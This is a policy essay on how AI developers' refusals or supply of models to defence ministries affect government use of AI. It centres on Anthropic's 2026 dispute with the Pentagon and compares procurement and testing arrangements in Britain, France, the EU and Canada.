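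The assumption of no delay was therefore false, but the delay did the military very little harm because it kept using Claude during it. Anthropic could have left the military without a model only by withdrawing Claude at once. No other developer's model was available on the classified systems in mid-February, so the Pentagon would have started a war without one. But Amodei had promised a smooth transition, and Trump had threatened the company with prosecution if it didn't help.

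Capability is harder to compare. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. He had led the fight against Anthropic, so he had a strong incentive to praise its replacements. Another official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official's main complaint was about missing features, such as the ability to build agents or connect the model to an inbox.

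Rivals' models were probably good enough for summarizing documents but not for hacking, since the NSA was reportedly using Mythos that spring despite the exclusion. A developer is hardest to replace when its model can do something no rival's can, but that advantage may last only a few months.

Switching models also carries a risk. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people over-trust machines, worried in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that staff who had learned to catch Claude's mistakes would keep looking for those while the new model made different ones.

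### Whether rivals' terms got weaker

Before Anthropic refused, the Pentagon was demanding that four leading developers allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes", Axios reported in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). In May the Pentagon announced that eight companies would supply their models "for lawful operational use". Kahn told DefenseScoop that the phrase acknowledged public worries (*DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*). But it is hard to see the phrase as a concession, since it adds nothing to what Hegseth ordered in January.

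OpenAI's and Google's known terms on autonomous weapons are weaker than the limit Anthropic wanted. The surveillance wording OpenAI added in March is firmer in places. Most of the other companies' terms are unpublished.

The military's terms were looser under OpenAI and Google than under Anthropic's old contract for Claude, which had both limits. But the Pentagon was no longer willing to accept those limits from any developer, so Anthropic could have stayed only on the Pentagon's terms. Compared with that alternative, its refusal did not loosen the terms.

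Anthropic's refusal may even have strengthened OpenAI's contract, because critics could compare the February text with the position of a company that had just lost its place over the same issue. Without it, far fewer people would have read the clauses, and OpenAI would have had less reason to add to them in March.

The effect on bargaining changed within weeks. At the end of February the Pentagon was losing its only supplier for classified work and was about to go to war, so OpenAI had more leverage than any developer was likely to have again soon. By May, Michael was pleased to have "diversity of supply". The Pentagon had eight suppliers and could in theory replace any one of them with the other seven, but fewer could replace a frontier model, because several mainly supply chips, cloud services or other infrastructure.

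Small companies joined the competition too. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reported that generals and investors were suddenly calling defense AI startups. The May agreements also brought in open models, which the Pentagon can copy and run itself. Their developers can forbid a use in the license but can't take back copies the Pentagon already has.

Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, so the Pentagon would probably have found more suppliers eventually. The refusal gave it a reason to hurry, so the next developer to ask for limits will have less leverage.

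After Google left Project Maven in 2018, Palantir took over the work and turned it into the Maven Smart System (Defense One, 2026). The military used that system in Iran in 2026. Google's refusal kept its own engineers out of the project but didn't stop it.

### Whether being replaceable is an excuse

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who needs work and is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he declines, the job will go to someone without his scruples who will pursue the research with more zeal. If only results mattered, George should take the job. Williams thought this answer was incomplete, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves.

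The best argument for taking part is that it might protect people who would otherwise be hurt. A family living near a naval base is safer if the targeting software is more accurate, whether or not its developer feels guilty. If a careful supplier's model would lead to fewer strikes on schools than its rival's, refusing the contract to avoid guilt could lead to more deaths.

Every supplier can use the same excuse at once, that its rivals would step in if it refused. OpenAI can point to Google, Google to xAI, and xAI to OpenAI. Each is right about the others, yet if all three refused, the Pentagon would have a much harder time. If the excuse is accepted from every company, none of them is responsible for what they did together. Each company also earns money if its prediction about its rivals is believed.

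The argument that a rival would otherwise supply the government can justify a company's doing so only if its terms or its model would be safer than the rival's. For example, the company might retrain a model that mistakes buses for troop carriers, while a rival would ship a model with the same fault. By February 2026 the Pentagon had told Anthropic to give up the clearest differences between its terms and everyone else's. The other differences were mostly in Claude's training and the company's testing, which might have had some value, though nobody outside the company could measure it.

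### What refusing brought

Anthropic's refusal got the public's attention. A photograph published by The Intercept shows protesters displaying "killer robots" in front of the Capitol on March 6 to oppose OpenAI's contract. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth that month about the use of AI in the Iran strikes. The letter probably had more to do with the deaths at Minab than with Anthropic, but the dispute had already made people ask what the military was doing with Claude.

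Some military contractors dropped Anthropic within days of the designation, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Other customers may have chosen the company because it refused, including people who boycotted ChatGPT, but its accounts don't list them separately. Anthropic's revenue growth sped up around the time it refused, but it was also releasing better models, which is probably what most businesses were paying for.

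Anthropic's refusal set a mixed precedent. On the day of the deadline, OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's red lines, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). That made it awkward for OpenAI to sign a contract without any limits. But OpenAI still signed a contract, and no other large developer has publicly given up Pentagon business over the same two uses. Companies could see that Anthropic survived refusing, but also that refusing led to two lawsuits and threatened billions of dollars in revenue.

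The replacement argument is only partly right that a developer loses influence by refusing. Anthropic lost its say over how the Pentagon used AI, but it kept meeting White House officials and helped interest senators in limits on autonomous weapons. By September the administration was divided. A top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklisting despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

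### Whether supplying speeds up military competition

An army that can find and strike targets in minutes pressures its enemies to do the same, and in their hurry they could easily skip testing. Each supplier may add to this pressure, even if its own model works well. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Project Maven's founding director, doubted that speed was the right goal. "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" he asked at a workshop in June.

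Suppliers contribute engineering work as well as models. The 2025 contracts committed the four developers to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage". Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that their engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon. Without that help, the military would have had to adapt commercial models by itself, presumably more slowly.

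Governments make their own version of the replacement argument: if the United States holds back, its rivals will go ahead anyway. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its agreement, citing adversaries that were building AI into their operations. This is a good reason to have some military AI, since an army needs to be able to defend itself. It is a weaker reason to drop a particular limit, such as a ban on the Pentagon building files on Americans, because China's progress with drones doesn't depend on that limit.

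Anthropic's refusal did not slow American adoption. By May more than 1.3 million Pentagon staff had used GenAI.mil, and the search for replacements brought more companies onto classified networks. Anthropic probably affected the pace more when it supplied the first model on those networks, which Kahn said "paved the way" for the others. Refusing in 2024, when the Pentagon had no approved alternative, would have been more likely to slow adoption.

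### Supplying and refusing in numbers

Suppose the Pentagon tells the drone-footage company to drop its ban on night use. Any available model would cause one mistaken attack on a bus each month, or 24 over two years. If the company signs, it keeps its meetings with officials and has a 20 percent chance of persuading them to adopt a rule that halves the mistakes. This lowers the expected total by 10 percent, to 21.6. If the company refuses, it has no influence and a rival takes over.

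| What happens after a refusal | Mistaken attacks if the company supplies | Mistaken attacks if it refuses | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equal model is ready at once on the same terms | 21.6 | 24.0 | Supply |
| The military makes no night attacks for six months | 21.6 | 18.0 | Refuse |
| For six months, tired analysts work without a model and make 1.5 mistakes a month | 21.6 | 27.0 | Supply |
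| The Pentagon runs the old model at night for six months | 21.6 | 24.0 | Supply |
| After public criticism, the rival accepts a limit that prevents a quarter of the mistakes | 21.6 | 18.0 | Refuse |
| The rival's model makes 20 percent more mistakes | 21.6 | 28.8 | Supply |

The first row uses all the replacement argument's assumptions, yet supplying prevents only 2.4 attacks in two years. That advantage comes entirely from the company's influence. If the company has no chance of persuading anyone, there are 24 attacks whether it supplies or refuses.

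A delay favors refusing only if the military stops attacking at night during the delay. In 2026 it didn't stop using Claude, so the fourth row is the closest match and the delay changes nothing. The 20 percent chance of influence looks too high, because the public record has no clear case of a Pentagon supplier getting a safety rule that officials had resisted. If the chance is 2 percent, supplying leads to about 23.8 mistaken attacks. Refusing then leads to fewer if it gets the rival to accept limits that prevent just over 1 percent of the mistakes. If the rival's model is also 20 percent worse, the limits have to prevent about 18 percent.

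If a developer would gain little influence by supplying the government, and its refusal would leave no real gap in supply, the result of refusing depends on the rival's terms and the quality of its model. For surveillance, OpenAI's March wording may well be enough of an improvement to favor refusing. For autonomous weapons, no rival is known to have won a firmer limit after Anthropic refused, so the main reason to refuse is not wanting to take part.

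## Suppliers and governments outside the United States

The American record may not be typical. The United States has the world's largest military budget and most of the world's leading AI developers, so the Pentagon could drop one supplier and sign eight others within about two months. Britain, France and Canada also buy AI for defense, but they have fewer domestic companies to choose from. If contracts generally make governments more willing to listen to developers about safety, there should be some evidence of it in these countries too.

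### Britain tests models in one department and buys them in another

Britain signed a memorandum with Anthropic on February 13, 2025, and published a similar one with OpenAI that July. Neither is binding or commits the government to buy anything. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is mostly about helping citizens use public services online and doesn't mention defense. The government later chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for its website, which will start by helping people find work, according to Anthropic. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is broader, covering data centers and listing "defence and security" among the areas where the two sides may work together.

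Both memorandums leave safety to the AI Security Institute, which tests leading models. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which signed the memorandums. Anthropic and the institute agreed to continue their research on the capabilities and security risks of AI models. OpenAI and the government might also set up a program for sharing technical information.

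Anthropic gave the institute early access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight months before it signed its memorandum. OpenAI was also sharing its frontier models for safety evaluations before it signed, according to TechRepublic's *UK Deepens Ties With OpenAI to Compete With US & China*. Neither company had a publicly known contract with Britain's armed forces.

The Ministry of Defence buys mainly from other companies. In January 2026 it named 26 suppliers for Asgard, an army program that uses AI to speed up targeting decisions. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) values the framework at £900 million and notes that half the suppliers are small or medium-sized British firms. Critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* warned that faster targeting would kill more civilians.

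The same month, the UK Ministry of Defence published its *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026), a follow-on deal for software that supports decisions up to "live operational" ones. Among frontier developers, Google has the largest known role. Particle.news' *MoD Awards £400 Million Sovereign Cloud Contract to Google for Defence AI* describes British data centers running Google's AI for defense intelligence staff. No public evidence suggests that any of these suppliers has used its contract to press a safety concern.

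Government has therefore received more safety information from the institute than through the defense contracts, at least as far as is publicly known. The institute runs its own tests, so officials don't have to take the company's word for the results. A developer also has less reason to hide a fault from testers who aren't deciding whether to buy the model.

But the institute isn't fully separate from the government's commercial interests. DSIT wants OpenAI's help with data centers and is a customer of Anthropic. Ministers can also change what the institute works on. In February 2025 they renamed it, replacing "Safety" with "Security". Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported the change together with the Anthropic deal. Here the state itself narrowed the idea of safety, whereas critics of defense contracts worry that a supplier will do so to suit the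 state.

The institute's tests also don't cover every fault that matters to soldiers. They might show that a model could help a hacker, but probably not that it mistakes buses for troop carriers at night. The Ministry of Defence tests for that kind of fault in a pilot program, the AI Model Arena, which tries out models in realistic missions and against deliberate attempts to fool them. CSIS wants the ministry to make the arena permanent and to use its results when monitoring models already in service, because a model that passed its tests can get worse as conditions change. It also recommends that the institute help train the ministry's AI buyers, which suggests that they don't routinely benefit from the institute's knowledge.

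Britain's faster defence buying will put more pressure on testing. In April 2026 the Ministry of Defence opened a route for buying software and AI in three months. Contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken an average of six and a half years.

British testers also depend on the US government for access to models. Its June 2026 order restricting two of Anthropic's models applied to all foreign nationals, which would include most of the institute's staff. Indian developers lost access to the models overnight (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Even a foreign government with an excellent testing institute can lose access to the models it most needs to test.

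### How Britain might handle a refusal

The Ministry of Defence's directive on AI calls for access to the data and algorithms behind the systems it buys. CSIS points out that this access depends on the supplier's cooperation and gives no protection if the supplier goes bankrupt or refuses. It proposes that a neutral third party hold a copy of the model's weights and training data. Contracts would also name a successor in advance and require a minimum notice period before a supplier withdraws or materially changes its service.

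Suppose the company with the faulty drone-footage model gives 90 days' notice because the ministry has dropped the ban on night use. The company keeps its independence but has no leverage, because the ministry collects the stored copy, hands it to the named successor and continues flying at night.

This would be less strict than NSPM-11's rule that suppliers need the government's approval for material changes, but it would have much the same effect on a developer that hopes to enforce a limit by threatening to withdraw.

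These clauses are only recommendations, but Britain is already paying to make models easier to replace. On December 2, 2026, it announced a £3.1 million contract with Arondite, a British defense company. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) says Arondite's software will let the armed forces swap models from many suppliers without replacing the underlying systems.

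### Mistral and the French armed forces

France's one obvious domestic supplier is Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023. It is the only EU company with competitive language models, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military*. In March 2025 it signed a first, preliminary agreement with AMIAD, the AI agency of the French Ministry of the Armed Forces, the ministry announced.

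A three-year framework agreement followed in December. The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026) reports that AMIAD oversees the agreement, which gives the armed forces and public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission access to Mistral's models, software and services. The ministry has not disclosed the agreement's value. In *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*, Army Recognition expected the first uses to be mostly staff work, such as translating manuals and summarizing reports.

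The work has since expanded beyond manuals to drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and running Pendragon, a unit of military robots, according to *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026). Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) mentions joint research on robotics and embedded systems (software built into equipment). OpenAI, by contrast, promised not to run its models on hardware in the field.

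Mistral's restriction on military use covers only products on its own platform. Its *Usage Policy*, in the version of November 28, 2025, bans content related to "weapons development, military and warfare", which appears stricter than any of its American rivals' rules. But the policy doesn't apply to models that run on a customer's or partner's computers, or to the open models that anyone can download. An army officer who is barred from planning a raid with the public chatbot could therefore do so with the same model on a ministry server without breaking the policy. Any limit on that use would have to be in the contract, which is unpublished.

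Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, doesn't seem to want a say in how defense ministries use its AI. "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," he said in AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used by defence* (2026). He argued that a defense ministry has far more legitimacy to decide this than a technology supplier, although he accepted that Mistral is responsible for choosing its customers. Mensch runs an AI developer, but his argument is close to the one Emil Michael made against Anthropic.

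Mensch told a French commission of inquiry that the army should not let Anthropic's Mythos scan its code, because the resulting dependence would be almost impossible to reverse. He may well be right, but he was also advising France to avoid a competitor's product, and he claimed that Mistral's own models could find the same flaws. His testimony is evidence that a national supplier can get attention for a warning about foreign technology, but it doesn't show that officials would listen to a warning about Mistral's technology.

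Mensch may have few warnings of that kind to give. He told AFP there was "absolutely no sense" in the idea of advanced AI running amok, because Mistral always deploys models where "we can unplug them". When models run on the ministry's own computers, the ministry rather than Mistral would have to shut them down.

### Whether a national champion has more leverage

Mistral should have more leverage than Anthropic had, since France wants to avoid relying on American AI and has no other comparable French company. If Mistral demanded a ban on letting its models choose targets, the French defense ministry could accept the ban, buy from an American company, or keep using the copies it already had. If new models are much better every six months, those copies might be good enough for a year but far out of date after two. Mistral's leverage therefore comes mainly from the ministry's need for its next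 model, and would take time to have an effect.

Mistral's defense revenue and its promise to customers reduce that leverage. Defense work for France, Singapore and Luxembourg brings in 10 to 15 percent of its revenue, a much larger share than Anthropic got from its Pentagon contract. Mistral also promises its customers "total sovereignty" over their weapons, and if it overruled one army, the others would question that promise.

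France is also trying to avoid being locked in to particular suppliers. La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026) reports that the arms procurement agency is rewriting its contract clauses to require open architectures, so that AI from start-ups and AMIAD can be integrated into military systems. Open architectures could help Mistral get its AI into equipment made by big contractors such as Thales, but they could also make Mistral easier to replace later.

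Being a French national champion doesn't help a company much abroad. Mistral, Thales and Safran were among the companies behind Arcadia, a military command-and-control program that failed to win EU funding in October. According to La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026), the project seemed too French, despite having partners from several countries. A national champion that can't easily win European funding has another reason to stay on good terms with the French government.

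Mistral probably has enough leverage to get a good price and generous access to officials. It might also have enough to win a limit on how its models are used, but it hasn't publicly asked for one.

### Canada's thin record

Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models, signed a non-binding memorandum on public services with the Government of Canada (*Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence*, 2025). Hemmadi reported in *Cohere had contract with Canadian cyber intelligence agency, documents reveal* that the company had also sold services to that agency. Thales plans to use Cohere's AI in servicing naval ships, according to The Logic (2025). BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses* mentions an earlier partnership on AI research and safety. There is too little public information to tell whether officials acted on anything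 Cohere told them.

### The military exclusion in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is one of the broadest AI laws in the world, but it doesn't cover systems that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A model that an army uses only to find enemy vehicles in drone footage is exempt, but the Act would apply if the police borrowed it to look for stolen cars.

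A European developer that refused a military use therefore couldn't ask an AI regulator to stop the army from using its model in a way the developer thought unsafe. It would have only its contract to rely on, as The Next Web's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026) points out. The article adds that Anthropic "at least had a court to go to", which overstates the contrast. Anthropic sued over free speech and procurement rules, not under an AI law, and a European company could also ask its national courts to review a punishment for refusing.

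Some experts think the exclusion is out of date. *Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute Reverberates in European Capitals* (Ball, 2026) quotes Ingvild Bode, a researcher on war, who argued that civilian and military rules should be discussed together because the same companies and models serve both markets. Tsvetelina van Benthem, an Oxford lecturer in international law, suggested that victims of an unlawful strike would struggle to hold the US government to account but might sue the company for supplying a system that couldn't comply with the laws of war. A developer with offices in many countries could face such cases in several of them. Fear of being sued might make a supplier insist on limits that its customer doesn't want.

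### What differs between countries

| | United States | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of suppliers | Eight companies cleared for classified networks in May 2026 | Many, with software for swapping models on the way | Mistral is the only leading domestic developer |
| Who tests or supervises the models | A Commerce Department center, and the agencies that use them | An institute in DSIT, and the Ministry of Defence | AMIAD, which also develops tools with Mistral |
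| Developers' limits on military use | Some, mostly tied to existing law or weakly worded | None published | Mistral's public ban doesn't apply on ministry computers |
| Known punishment for refusing | Anthropic's exclusion | None | None |

Resilience Media found no public break between a European defense ministry and a frontier developer like the one in Washington. But no developer in Europe is known to have refused a ministry's terms, so the lack of punishments doesn't show that governments there are gentler. Britain's Procurement Act 2023 lets ministers bar a supplier on national security grounds, and a French law of the same year widened the state's power to requisition goods and services in an emergency. Neither government is known to have used these powers against an AI developer. Unlike European governments, the United States can also cut off most of the world's best models at the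 source.

A government can cope with a supplier's refusal more easily if it has many suppliers or holds its own copies of the models. A government with only one good domestic supplier can still protect itself by holding copies, as France does.

Separate testing matters most when a tester finds a fault in a model that the armed forces have just bought. Staff at Britain's institute could report the fault without admitting to a bad purchase, while AMIAD's staff would be criticizing their own project.
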